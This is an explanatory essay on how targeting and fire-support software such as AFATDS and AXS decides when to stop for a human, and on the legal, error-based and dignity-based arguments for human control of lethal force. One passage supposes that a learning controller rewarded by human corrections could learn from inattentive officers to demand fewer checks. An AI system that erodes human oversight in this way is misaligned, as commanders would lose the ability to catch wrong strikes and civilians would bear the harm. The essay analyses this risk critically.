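# Human Decision Points in Automated Targeting and Fire Support, and Who Answers for the Strike

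## What is a targeting chain, and what does it mean for a person to be "in the loop"?

Targeting is the military process of choosing what to attack and with what. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting doctrine for all the American services, defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that a commander might act against. The targeting chain, which soldiers also call the kill chain, is the series of steps from noticing a target to attacking it and checking the result. Software now does part of this work. It picks vehicles out of drone video, ranks them, matches them to guns and passes orders to the crews. Armed forces that use such software usually say that a person remains "in the loop", a phrase that has a fairly exact meaning but that people often use loosely.

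### The six steps

American doctrine divides the chain into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Suppose an army is fighting near a village, and an enemy rocket launcher mounted on a lorry has pulled into an orchard 300 metres from the nearest houses.

A drone's video shows a long vehicle under the trees that was not there yesterday. This is the find step, and the vehicle is still only an "emerging target", something worth a closer look. The staff may pursue it at once, hand it to a slower planning process, or keep watching if they cannot tell what it is. They may also discard it or, if it turns out to be an ambulance, add it to the no-strike list.

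To fix the target, the staff turn more sensors on it. By the end of this step they should have a positive identification, coordinates accurate enough for the weapon, and an estimate of how long the opportunity will last. A launcher can fire and drive off, so the estimate may be a few minutes. Tracking means keeping the vehicle in view from then on. If it disappears behind houses, they will probably have to fix it again, because the lorry that comes out the other side may be a different one.

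The decision to attack comes in the fourth step, "target", which confusingly shares its name with the whole activity. The staff first validate the target by checking that it fits the commander's guidance, that an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when and how it may use violence), and that no other restriction protects it. They then choose a weapon, estimate the damage to the village, make sure that no friendly aircraft or troops are in the way, and present an option to whoever has the authority to approve it. In the "engage" step, the order goes to the firing unit. Identification continues during the attack because a change on the ground, such as a family walking into the orchard, may still affect the decision. Finally, someone assesses the result, and a commander may authorise another attempt after a confirmed miss.

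The six steps don't necessarily require six people. They overlap, and the Joint Chiefs note that one aircraft with both cameras and weapons may carry out the first five by itself, with much less coordination and approval than usual. They also describe the sensing steps as heavy on surveillance and the "target" and "engage" steps as heavy on decision making. That is true of the workload, but if the vehicle is misidentified in the fix step, the mistake looks like a fact to whoever makes the decision.

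### Days or minutes

When staffs have time to plan, they use deliberate targeting, which covers known targets that they have scheduled for attack or hold ready on call. Intelligence officers build a folder on the shed where the launcher is kept at night, specialists compare munitions, and the joint force commander approves, rejects or amends a prioritised list of many targets, including the shed. Dynamic targeting covers targets identified too late for the plan, usually within the current 24 hours, and may leave only minutes to act. The U.S. Air Force warns in *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* against equating the two with fixed and mobile targets. Staffs can plan a strike on a launcher that moves between three known sheds, but a bunker that a patrol discovers this morning is too late for the plan.

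Planned targets also go through the six steps on the day of the strike, but mostly to confirm earlier decisions. In the dynamic case, too, people make many of the decisions beforehand, in general terms. For targets that will not wait, the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise commanders to settle as much as possible in advance: which kinds of target come first, who may approve an attack, and how much risk to civilians and friendly troops is acceptable. A U.S. Marine Corps fire support manual directs staff to work out before the battle which enemy assets' loss would most help the plan. Artillery software can then analyse targets against that guidance. The officer who approves a strike on the launcher at noon is therefore applying priorities that other people set the week before. When the expected collateral damage exceeds a set threshold, American procedure is to refer the target to the Secretary of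 Defense or the president.

### Who does what in a fire mission

Fire support is the help that artillery, rockets, naval guns and aircraft give to forces on the ground. Its basic unit is the fire mission. *Call for Indirect Fire*, a U.S. Marine Corps handout for new officers, describes the observer as the eyes of the mission, the fire direction centre as the brain and the firing unit as the muscle.

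The observer sends a call for fire in three short transmissions, and the centre reads each one back. The first identifies the caller and the type of mission. The second gives the location. The third describes the target ("one rocket launcher, stationary, in the open") and how the observer would like the guns to attack it. The call is "a request, not an order". The centre decides which guns will fire, how many rounds and what kind of shell, tells the observer, and computes the settings for the guns. Normally the crews fire when ready. If the observer has specified "at my command", they load and wait until the observer tells them to fire.

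The people at the centre work from the observer's description of the target, so what they know depends a good deal on what the call's format includes. The version that new Marine officers learn has a set phrase, "danger close", for friendly troops within 600 metres of the impact, but no set phrase for a village.

The commander, who is above these three, issues the guidance and either approves attacks or delegates the authority to approve them. A legal adviser, called a judge advocate in the US military, advises the commander and staff on the law of war and the rules of engagement but does not make the decision. In a mission that lasts a few minutes, the lawyer may have no direct part, and legal advice then affects the strike only through rules written earlier.

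### In, on and out of the loop

When software takes over some of these jobs, a person can be in, on or out of the loop. With a human in the loop, the system cannot attack until a person approves that attack. With a human on the loop, the system proceeds by itself while a person watches and can stop it, so the attack goes ahead if the person does nothing. With the human out of the loop, nobody approves or supervises the individual attack once the system is active. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have older names for the first two arrangements, management by consent and management by exception.

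| Position | Human-factors term | The launcher in the orchard | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Management by consent | Software labels the vehicle a launcher and proposes a gun; an officer must approve | No attack |
| On the loop | Management by exception | Software labels the vehicle and starts a countdown; an officer may cancel | The attack goes ahead |
| Out of the loop | No common term | A munition circles the district, searches for launchers and dives on one | The attack goes ahead |

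Management by exception is harder for the supervisor than it looks. Air traffic controllers who oversee automation this way have little evidence to justify stepping in early, but if they wait, they take over a situation that is already going wrong.

The Pentagon uses different terms in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published by Just Security, roughly matches "in the loop" to the directive's semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to its operator-supervised ones. The match is loose because a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" selected by an operator, even if the operator did not pick out each member. In the article's example, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the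 time the swarm arrives. It is uncertain whether the original approval still covers a single tank in a hedge.

Weapons that work with nobody in or on the loop have existed for decades. The Israeli Harpy drone could detect and destroy radar emitters by itself in the early 1990s, and Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, a munition that Russia deployed in February 2025, as autonomous. Other systems allow a human to be either in or on the loop, and the user decides which. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, meaning that the drone can fly the whole mission by itself under supervision. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final call on each target, which puts the operator in the loop. "In the loop" therefore describes how a force uses a system, and the force can change how it uses it.

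### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Much of the software in this field consists of decision-support systems, which propose, rank or describe targets and leave the attack to people. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, trace such systems back to the 1970s, when they relied on intricate decision trees that experts built by hand. With machine learning, these systems can now learn patterns from large amounts of data and process more kinds of it, such as imagery, radar, intercepted calls and social media posts. An autonomous weapon system, by contrast, selects and engages targets without further human action once activated. It need not contain any AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons.

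*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, compares the two kinds of system. Autonomous weapons operate only in the part of the chain where the attack takes place, whereas decision-support systems can be used at almost any stage, from drawing up target lists to assessing damage. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something prevents it, while the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to a death only if someone believes it and acts on it.

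The same algorithm can serve in a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon. Take a program that has learned to recognise rocket launchers in video. Connected to a screen at headquarters, it draws a box around a launcher for an officer to consider. Installed in a munition that is allowed to attack whatever the program recognises, the same code is part of an autonomous weapon. A whole weapon system can also switch between the two roles. In manual mode, the operator of a Patriot air defence system decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, while in "auto-fire" mode the system engages it independently. Wood and colleagues treat decision support and autonomous weapons separately because a criticism of one kind of system may not apply to another. They are right, but which criticism applies to a system like the Patriot depends on its configuration and its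 orders on the day.

### What the law asks someone to know

Three duties govern an attack, whatever machinery is used. They are part of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) and of customary law, and each depends on someone knowing certain facts.

Distinction means aiming only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians or their property. Before a strike on a vehicle in an orchard, for example, someone has to know that it is a launcher.

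The rule of proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Applying this rule requires knowing who is in the houses at this hour, what the shells will do at 300 metres, and how much military advantage destroying this launcher would bring today. Staffs follow a set procedure to produce a collateral damage estimate, which helps with the first two. No procedure can determine the third, and weighing lives against military advantage requires judgement. The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore rule out deciding a strike solely by a "mechanistic or numeric process" or on casualty estimates alone.

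Precautions are the feasible steps to verify the target and limit harm, including calling off an attack when it becomes clear that the target is not what it seemed. To take them, someone must know the alternatives (looking again with the drone, using a smaller warhead, waiting an hour) and whether anything has changed since the approval.

The law does not require a person to find all this out unaided. Blanchard and Bruun report that governments and lawyers broadly accept that people may rely on machines for some of it, within limits, but dispute what those limits are. The user of an autonomous weapon makes the legal assessment before activating it, so the assessment may be out of date by the time the weapon strikes. The user of a decision-support system makes the assessment when giving approval, using information the software has already filtered.

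Suppose the long vehicle in the orchard is a farmer's lorry carrying irrigation pipe. A recognition program labels it a launcher, and the analyst, who has forty more labels to check, confirms it. The fire direction centre picks shells that suit a launcher, the legal adviser notes that launchers are lawful targets and that the damage estimate is within limits, the commander approves a validated target, and the crew fires. Several people were in the loop, and each competently handled what the previous one passed on, but none of them decided whether the vehicle was a launcher. Blanchard and Bruun warn of operators who exercise "only nominal oversight" and passively approve what the system recommends, which turns a decision-support system into an autonomous weapon in practice. Speed makes this more likely, and so does automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even against other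 evidence. A person can be present at every step and still decide nothing, and this is hard to detect because the record of approvals would look the same if the analyst had studied the video for ten minutes.

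## How does a fire-support computer decide when to stop and ask a person?

An analyst can study a video for ten minutes only if the mission waits that long. Someone has to choose the intervention points, which are the steps at which the software stops for a person to decide or at which a person can stop it. American artillery officers have written fairly openly about how they make that choice in the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS), which the US Army first fielded in 1996.

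AFATDS receives reports of targets, ranks them, picks a weapon for each and sends orders to the firing units. A manager at Raytheon, which developed AFATDS, called it a "rules-based expert system" in AFCEA's *Gunnery Tool Hits the Mark*, a trade article from the years after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This means people wrote its rules by hand, unlike those of the image-recognition programs in newer software such as the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, so an officer can look up the condition that will make it stop.

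### Two approvals for one missile

*Joint Targeting with the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS)*, a November 1995 paper by Army major Hughes, describes how a mission would run. A division in Texas had just finished testing the first version of the system. In the paper's example, an intelligence system reports an enemy surface-to-surface missile to the computer at a corps headquarters, which directs several divisions. The software finds the missile on the high-payoff target list, the commander's ranking of the enemy assets whose loss would most help the plan, and pairs it with a weapon. It then checks the proposed attack against the coordination measures, which are lines, corridors and zones that staff have entered on the digital map to keep fire away from aircraft, friendly troops and protected places.

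In Hughes's example, the attack fails this test because the missile's path crosses an air corridor. An amber warning appears in the operator's "intervention window", meaning somebody must coordinate before the mission can continue. The operator clicks "OK", and the software sends a message to an Army liaison team at the air operations centre. The target appears on the team's screen with a handshake icon. An operator there presses the icon and, after coordinating with the air staff, approves or denies the request. If the request is approved, the order goes to the firing unit.

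Two people have now approved the attack, but both were dealing with airspace. The operator at corps passed the question on and the liaison team answered it. Neither had to consider whether the object was a missile or who lived near it, because the warning was about a corridor. The approvals still matter because a rocket could hit a friendly aircraft.

Hughes expected even the operator's click at corps to disappear. In the "optimum system", the mission would pass through that headquarters with "no operator intervention". He wrote that the planners had meant AFATDS to work this way. The air component would still have input on the mission.

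### Deciding before the battle

The software's users mostly decide this through its settings. Boutelle and Filak (1996) explain in *AFATDS* that operators can enter the "points and conditions" at which a mission needs a human decision to continue. A commander can choose to approve every mission or let those that meet certain criteria go forward automatically. They wrote that the software could match weapons to mobile missiles such as Scuds "in seconds and without human intervention". Boutelle was the Army's project manager for the system, so he was probably inclined to describe it favorably. They also reported that AFATDS processed missions in 10 to 50 per cent of the time that Army training standards allowed, but this doesn't measure whether the targets were right.

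In a 2002 article in Field Artillery, the Army's artillery journal, Colonel James Boatner advised commanders to approve the "mission intervention rules" themselves, along with the settings that rank incoming targets. AFATDS gives each mission a value from 0 to 100. The value depends on the type of target, which friendly unit has priority for support, whether the target lies in an area the staff have marked as important, and whether it was already on an on-call list. Boatner's sample screen gives these factors weights of 70, 20, 10 and 0 per cent, respectively. If the software adds the weighted scores, a launcher that rates 100 for its type gets 70 points for type alone. The value expresses how much the commander wants such a target attacked if the report is true, and doesn't include an estimate of how likely that is.

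Boatner hoped that consistent settings would make the system predictable and "encourage commanders to process fire missions with less human intervention". The 4th Infantry Division in Texas had already greatly reduced human intervention in missions against enemy artillery. Its Firefinder radars track incoming shells and calculate where they came from. Eric Moran and Dominic Swayne, two of the division's officers, explained in Field Artillery (2001) that AFATDS checks each detection against the coordination measures. If the weapon is of a type on the high-payoff list, the software then sends the mission to the firing unit "without user intervention". The staff have decided in advance which fires are cleared. The division set up the process this way for speed, and it gave every target type a time limit, after which an unprocessed mission lapses.

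The same issue of the journal shows that many other points where a person could intervene could also be changed. At the time, calls for fire went through three levels of staff in turn before they reached the guns. Major General Toney Stricklin, who ran the Army's artillery school, wanted to send the calls to the guns first, while AFATDS checked them against the commander's intent and cleared the fires.

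Urgent requests for air strikes already worked differently from the mission that Hughes described. Each headquarters on the way up received a copy, and the request proceeded unless the staff at one of them sent back "Denied". An officer at a single terminal could therefore be in the loop for a rocket mission that raised an amber warning and on the loop for an air request.

### The rule, and three missions

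Without its menus and message formats, the logic in these accounts comes down to four questions:

1. Is this type of target on the commander's list?
2. Is the report recent enough, and the location exact enough, for this type?
3. Does the attack stay clear of every protected area, boundary and air corridor on the map?
4. Has the commander allowed missions of this kind to go forward automatically?

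If every answer is yes, the software sends the order to the guns. Otherwise, the mission does not go forward automatically and may lapse, wait in a queue or produce a warning, depending on which test it failed. The real system has many more settings, but this simplified version is enough to work through some invented missions.

Suppose a radar detects rockets coming from a bare hillside, ten kilometres from the nearest house. Launchers are on the target list, the report is forty seconds old, the location is accurate, and the map shows nothing to protect. The commander has already allowed the computer to process enemy artillery targets automatically, so the order reaches the firing unit before anyone at headquarters has handled it. The human decision here was the commander's, made perhaps a day earlier about launchers in general.

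If the launcher is instead in the orchard, 300 metres from the village, it is inside the no-fire area, which the staff have drawn to extend 500 metres from the houses. The answer to the third question is then no, so the software halts the mission and prompts for a decision. The commander can ask a lawyer for advice, find out whether the villagers have left, or wait for the launcher to drive away.

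The last mission follows every rule and still targets the wrong place. Two launchers fire from opposite ends of a field, 420 metres apart. The radar can store only 99 detections, so its operator has switched on a function that averages all detections within a radius of 238 metres into a single point. Moran and Swayne warn that this can generate a target more than 200 metres from the real weapon. Here the point falls halfway between the launchers, on a farmhouse that nobody has marked on the map. The target type is on the list, the report is fresh, the map shows no restriction, and the commander has released such missions, so the order to fire on the farmhouse goes out.

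The limit on location error would catch this only if the report included an error figure that accounted for the averaging. In the system's early years, reports could lack even the ordinary error figure. FAS's *Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS)*, a 1998 reference page, calls the software's target selection standards "unworkable", in part because the Army's intelligence system did not send AFATDS location errors or acquisition times. Operators needed a fifteen-step workaround to transfer the proper target type.

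Stopping by exception protects against dangers that somebody foresaw and entered. It is weak against a false report, because the tests compare the report with lists and maps, not with what is actually on the ground. If the farmer's lorry full of irrigation pipe were parked on the hillside and reported as a "launcher", it would get through in the same way.

Commanders can make the software stop more often by drawing more zones. In a 2001 exercise on simulated Balkan terrain, which Colonel Charles Allen described in Field Artillery, the 4th Infantry Division put more than 400 no-fire and restricted areas around towns and protected sites. Whenever a mission fell inside one, AFATDS prompted for coordination, and a commander with the necessary authority decided whether to attack. This review was much fuller than the click at corps headquarters, because a lawyer and a civil affairs officer advised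 on the enemy unit, the threat it posed and the likely harm to civilians. The lawyer also recorded the decision and the circumstances.

Some officers objected that so many zones made the artillery too slow to respond. The staff also found that some built-up areas were empty or held only enemy troops, and Allen concluded that regular updates would have avoided some of the prompts. An outdated map can also fail to trigger a prompt when one is needed. If families take shelter in a hamlet outside all 400 zones, no prompt appears, and nobody notices that it is missing. Commanders do notice needless prompts, because they have to answer them, and can have the map corrected.

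### A controller that varies the number of checks

AFATDS has no setting for how certain a sensor's identification of a target is. In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, from about 2022, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff of the US Army War College propose basing the number of human checks a target gets on that certainty and on how much risk the commander will accept. They have in mind a large war with thousands of targets a day. AI could scan satellite images of a wide area in seconds, but its detections would then wait in a queue until analysts had time to look at them.

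Lowrance and colleagues' controller uses the algorithm's confidence in its detection and the commander's tolerance for risk, set on a dial, to choose one of three levels of human involvement for each target. At the maximum level, a person must verify the output of every stage before the target moves to the next. At the minimum level, software detects and tracks the target, chooses the weapon and estimates the danger to civilians and friendly forces, and a person is involved only at the end. The moderate level works like the minimum one, except that a person must inspect the detection or the danger estimate if it fails a strict threshold. At all three levels, only a human officer, such as a targeting officer, may validate the target and authorise the attack.

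The controller uses fuzzy logic, a method for writing rules with overlapping categories. With an ordinary cutoff of 70 for "high" confidence, a target that scores 69 goes to an analyst and one that scores 71 does not, although the scores are almost the same. In fuzzy logic, a score can belong partly to "moderate" and partly to "high", and each category's rules apply in proportion to how much the score belongs to it.

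Lowrance and colleagues give an example in which the commander's risk tolerance is 33 out of 100, which counts as half low and half moderate. The algorithm's confidence is 66, which counts as half moderate and half high. Each input has three categories, which makes nine rules, and four of them apply here, each with a strength of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Every rule recommends a level of human involvement, which the programmer writes as 0 for minimum, 0.5 for moderate and 1 for maximum. The controller then averages the recommendations, weighted by strength.

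In their example, moderate confidence with moderate tolerance leads to moderate involvement. Suppose that the programmer also chooses minimum for high confidence with moderate tolerance, maximum for moderate confidence with low tolerance, and moderate for high confidence with low tolerance. The output is then:

0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.5

An output below 0.25 means minimum oversight and one above 0.75 means maximum, so this target, which falls between them, gets moderate oversight. A small rise in confidence lowers the output slightly, without an abrupt switch from one rule to another.

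The design improves on a fixed list of exceptions because it would send an analyst a blurred shape that the algorithm can barely classify, even if the shape broke no rule on the map. But its safety depends on what the confidence score means.

### When the confidence is misplaced

Image classifiers usually produce that score with a function called softmax, which turns the network's raw scores into numbers that add up to one. Suppose a network has only three labels and gives the pipe lorry in the orchard a raw score of 5 for "launcher", 1 for "tank" and 0 for "lorry". Softmax raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. For "launcher" that is 148.4 ÷ (148.4 + 2.7 + 1), or about 98 per cent. This figure measures how far "launcher" leads the other two labels. It can be trusted as a probability only if someone has checked, on images like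 those from the battlefield, that detections scored at 98 per cent are right about 98 per cent of the time.

Lowrance and colleagues mostly treat the score as a probability, though they know it can be misleading. They note that a classifier trained on summer pictures of exposed vehicles is likely to make mistakes with half-hidden vehicles in winter. They recommend that units collect new images and retrain the classifier. They also recommend that analysts sometimes search the raw imagery without prompts from the AI, because a target the software misses never enters the queue.

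These measures will not help with the lorry this afternoon. Its score is 98, and if the commander has set risk tolerance to high, the controller's rule calls for minimum human involvement. The software picks a weapon, estimates the risks and delivers a finished proposal to the targeting officer. A real launcher under camouflage netting, with a score of 50, would get more human attention. The controller therefore directs analysts to cases with uncertain scores, which is a sensible use of their time, but it also withdraws them from cases in which the algorithm has given a high score to a misidentified object.

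The dial also applies one setting to many different targets. Lowrance and colleagues expect it to stay at that setting for some time, while each new target gets its own confidence score. If a commander turns it up because enemy troops are about to overrun a friendly position, the same setting would then apply to the orchard. The researchers say designers could add further inputs, including the likelihood of collateral damage, which seems close to essential.

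The remaining check is the officer who authorises the strike. The paper treats this check as a reason to accept more risk earlier on, and proposes giving several officers at different headquarters the power to authorise, so that a new queue doesn't form there. But the officer may be the first person to look at the target, and has to judge the detection, the weapon and the danger to the village together.

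Lowrance and colleagues present a design and leave experiments to future work, so the claim that it would speed up targeting responsibly has not yet been tested. They also suggest that machine learning could one day replace the handwritten rules, with the system earning rewards or penalties according to whether a human had to correct its past decisions. This would need great care, because an officer who approves a wrong target without noticing the error gives the system the same feedback as one who approves a right target. The system could then learn from inattentive officers that it needs fewer checks.

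### AFATDS and its successor in 2025 and 2026

AFATDS is still in use, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *RTX Raytheon to update AFATDS fire-support command and control* (2025) reported a $15.4 million Army contract in December 2025 for further upgrades. According to Lowrance and colleagues, leaders typically confirm with airspace managers that a mission is clear even after AFATDS has checked it, probably because they doubt that the software has the latest information. People have thus put back some of the stops that the system's planners hoped to remove.

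The Army is developing the Artillery Execution Suite (AXS) to replace AFATDS, largely because AFATDS is a single large program that is slow to update. Arnold, Hardin and colleagues (2026) report in *Armaments Center's zero-defect culture embraces Agile and other modern software development approaches* that the AXS team delivers new capabilities every three months. In September 2025, soldiers of the 4th Infantry Division fired a howitzer with a test version. Their commander said in *Early drops of new Army command software delight artillerists in drill* (Army Times, 2025) that the gun was ready to fire before the crew had finished digging in its supports.

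Key AXS screens look familiar to AFATDS users, including "Guidance", where commanders' rules go, which suggests that commanders will still set rules in advance. But the point at which a mission stops may be changing. The U.S. Army's *Army's developing Artillery Execution Suite completes first end-to-end fires thread*, an account of a May 2025 test, describes how developers had shifted AXS away from coordination and towards computing fire missions and sending them to launchers. A separate program, the Joint Targeting Integrated Command and Control Suite, is meant to handle coordination for corps and divisions. A warning like Hughes's amber one would presumably appear there, before the mission reached AXS.

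In February 2026 the 25th Infantry Division tried AXS in Hawaii with a data platform that uses AI. Observers used handheld devices to send data from ground and airborne sensors, and a fire direction officer worked out whether, when and how to engage. *Accelerating transformative technologies aids commanders' readiness across the Pacific* (Bailey, 2026) quotes Brigadier General Shane Taylor, whose office manages the programme, as saying that AI would remain a "decision aid" and that commanders would make the final judgement calls. Neither Bailey nor the Army's account of the 2025 test lists the conditions that halt a mission. A commander's final call could therefore mean reviewing every target afresh or, as Boatner recommended in 2002, approving the settings.

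AXS is part of Next Generation Command and Control, a wider system that the Army is expanding. *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026) reported contracts worth $93.6 million in October for more applications. The 4th Infantry Division had already planned exercises on AI for targeting. If an image classifier's detections enter the chain as ordinary reports, its "launcher" label will pass the target-list test just as the same label from an observer with binoculars would, unless someone writes a rule that treats the two differently.

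## Why should a person have to decide at all?

Every stop in a targeting chain takes time, and the officers who configured AFATDS removed many stops for that reason. Lawyers, campaigners and some soldiers think a human decision is worth the delay. Some cite the law, some the mistakes that machines make, and some the dignity of the people under attack. Many add that someone must be answerable for an unlawful strike, and they worry that there may be nobody to hold responsible if a malfunctioning weapon picks the wrong target by itself. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) ranks accountability first among the motives for demanding human control.

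### The duties of attack belong to people

The legal argument runs as follows:

1. Distinction, proportionality and precautions are duties of the people who plan, order and carry out attacks. Software has no duties.
2. Proportionality requires someone to weigh civilian lives against military advantage, and no common unit exists for the two.
3. A person who owes that judgement doesn't make it by adopting a machine's answer.
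4. A person must therefore make the judgement before an attack.

Few people dispute the first premise, which Kathleen Lawand, then head of the arms unit at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), stated in 2018: "It is humans who apply the law and are obliged to respect it." *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a US Army lawyer's case for meaningful human control, quotes Lawand.

In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, the philosopher Peter Asaro (2012) defends an international ban against scholars who think it would cause problems. He argues that distinction, proportionality and military necessity implicitly require human judgement. On his reading, the law obliges combatants to consider deliberately what lives and property each available course of action may destroy, rather than prescribing a calculation.

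The launcher in the orchard shows why the second premise is plausible. Suppose the damage estimate predicts one civilian death, whether the launcher is about to fire on a crowded town or its crew has run out of rockets and is waiting for a tow. That death may be acceptable in the first case and excessive in the second.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in June, adds that if the law relies on a person's judgement, that person needs the training, information, time and procedures to exercise it. An officer who cannot test what the software displays is only "applying the law to a representation of the situation".

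None of this shows that a person must approve each attack separately. Horowitz and Scharre, writing for a Washington think tank, describe a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot may have only seconds to act, relies entirely on sensors and processors, and leaves the missile's guidance to computers. They still count this as meaningful human control. If the pilot can meet the duty without seeing the target, perhaps a commander can meet it by deciding in advance where, when and against what a weapon may fire. Horowitz and Scharre also ask what problem would remain if an autonomous weapon could satisfy every existing rule. DiNapoli adds that if existing law already required a person in the process, nobody would need to ban such weapons.

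DiNapoli's point is weaker than it looks, because treaties often spell out rules that lawyers already believed existed. Some advocates reply that human control was always an implicit rule, which nobody had to write down while every weapon needed a person to use it.

The pilot is a harder case. The best reply is that the pilot's judgement is seconds old and covers one aircraft. A commander who releases a munition to search a district for six hours cannot know who will be standing beside each launcher it finds, or how much military value each launcher will have by then. Human Rights Watch argues that people who plan attacks must be able to foresee a system's effects, and that tests only partly show how a system that uses AI will behave. The legal argument therefore limits how far ahead, and for how many targets at once, a person may decide, but it doesn't establish that someone must press a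 button for every shot.

### People notice what nobody put on the list

The error argument is that a person should look before the weapon fires because this can prevent mistaken attacks. Whether to attack can depend on facts that nobody thought to list beforehand. Experienced people sometimes notice such facts unprompted, but a machine responds only to what its designers wrote or its training data contained.

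Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, defend an Aristotelian version of this. They argue that good judgement is largely a trained ability to see what a situation calls for, and that no rulebook can capture it. They describe a security service whose software flags an unarmed person as a threat. An officer reviews the video, sees no weapon, and the mistake goes no further.

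The argument for a human decision also applies when the software is right. A targeting system may correctly identify enemy combatants and still miss a reason to spare them. Suppose a launcher's crew has climbed down and is carrying an injured child out of a house. The label "launcher" is accurate, and the vehicle is still a lawful target, but many officers would wait.

Wood and Rebera argue against machines partly on the grounds that if people could write this ability down as rules, engineers would probably have built it in already. That inference is shaky, because programs that learn from examples do many things for which nobody can write the rules. Wood and Rebera also say, correctly, that no one can train a targeting system on every relevant factor, but the same is true of an officer. DiNapoli, who supports human control for other reasons, calls it "specious" to predict that AI will be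 unable to comply with distinction and proportionality, and points out that a machine never gets tired, hungry or bored.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known case for letting machines decide in the late 2000s. Soldiers are afraid, exhausted and sometimes angry, so some shoot too early or take revenge. A robot has no life to protect, so its designers could make it hold fire until the identification was certain, even if the enemy destroyed it first. It would not be angry about a dead friend, and it could combine reports from more sensors than a soldier can follow. Arkin claimed that robots might one day follow the laws of war more reliably than people do, though he didn't expect them to be flawless.

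*Crimes of Dispassion*, an article on the ethics of autonomous killing, objects that arguments of this kind too often depend on an idealised picture, comparing a robot that works as designed with soldiers as they really behave. A fair comparison would use the robot an army actually buys, in a war it was not trained for. Human Rights Watch warns that data from one conflict may be a poor guide to a system's performance in another. Arkin's claim could still be true of a particular system, but only testing under realistic conditions would show it.

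The argument that human review reduces harm from errors depends on how many mistakes reviewers catch and how much harm their delays cause. Imagine software that labels 1,000 vehicles and mistakes 40 lorries for launchers. If reviewers catch 30 of the mistakes, 10 lorries remain in danger, but the review has plainly been worthwhile. A later version makes only four mistakes. The reviewers, who have grown used to agreeing with it, catch just one, and their checks delay attacks on 20 real launchers long enough for them to fire. Someone who wanted human review only because it reduced harm would then have to consider dropping it. These figures are invented, and experiments would be needed to show how often real reviewers catch mistakes.

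The philosopher Jovana Davidovic argues in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (2022) that if a system works better without a person in the loop, safety can't be the reason to keep one there. Davidovic also describes how testing can make the person who remains less independent. Developers test a weapon together with its operators. Suppose the operators keep distrusting a correct identification because an object beside the target looks like a school bus but isn't one. If the developers remove the misleading detail from the screen, the operators agree with the software more often and accuracy improves.

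Each such change may be sensible. But the operators were supposed to notice what the software missed, and now they can notice only what the developers have chosen to show them. If an object really is a school bus, it may not appear on the screen.

### When there is no time to ask

Missile defence is the clearest case against waiting for human consent. The US Army's C-RAM system detects and tracks incoming rockets, shells and mortar rounds, then fires hundreds of 20-millimetre rounds at them. An operator certifies the target, but usually has very little time. A former operator quoted by DiNapoli said that this kind of involvement "starts to reach the limits of what humans can react to". Operators add little judgement if they approve every target, and any hesitation may let a rocket through.

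The US Navy's Aegis system can track and engage more than 100 targets at once. Its commander chooses a "doctrine", a set of instructions for each kind of threat, and may allow more autonomy against one kind than another. Davidovic regards this as a way to carry out the commander's intentions without a separate decision on each missile. It resembles the AFATDS settings and shares their weakness, which is that the commander has to foresee the threats.

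These examples are a strong argument against requiring a person to approve every engagement, but a weaker one against requiring approval for attacks on people. C-RAM aims at munitions, so when it works properly its fire kills nobody, and a delay endangers the people it protects. Defenders of human control can therefore allow such a system without allowing a munition that searches for soldiers to attack.

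A slow approval can also get people killed in an ordinary fire mission, for example if the staff spend ten minutes checking the orchard and the launcher fires on a town in the ninth. Christof Heyns, a leading critic of autonomous weapons, acknowledged, in remarks that Lawfare reported, that states like the technology because human decisions are often much slower than those of robots.

How much weight this deserves depends partly on who set the time limit. The enemy sets it by firing a rocket that will land in seconds, but an army that buys software to attack more targets per hour has chosen to shorten its own time for checking. Human Rights Watch argues that an army cannot create time pressure this way and then use it to excuse skipping precautions. Its example is ASGARD, a prototype that British forces tried out in Estonia in 2025 and presented as a way to cut targeting from hours or days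 to minutes. The launcher is a mixed case, because the army can't control whether it drives off at any moment but does decide whether the analyst has forty other labels to check.

### A death that somebody has considered

The dignity argument holds that every human being has a worth that others must respect, even when they may lawfully kill that person in war. At the least, this respect requires a person to consider whether each killing should happen. A machine can process data about a person but cannot understand what it means for that person to die. Leaving the decision to a machine therefore wrongs the victim, even if a careful human would have made the same choice, and regardless of how often either makes mistakes.

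Heyns made a version of this argument to the UN Human Rights Council in 2013, as UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. "War without reflection is mechanical slaughter," Heyns told the council, adding that the taking of any life deserves "as a minimum some deliberation", according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*. The reason Heyns gave, quoted in JURIST's *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics* (2013), was that machines "lack morality and mortality". Heyns asked for a moratorium at the time, and Heyns (2017) argued that the rights to life and dignity rule out full autonomy in the use of force.

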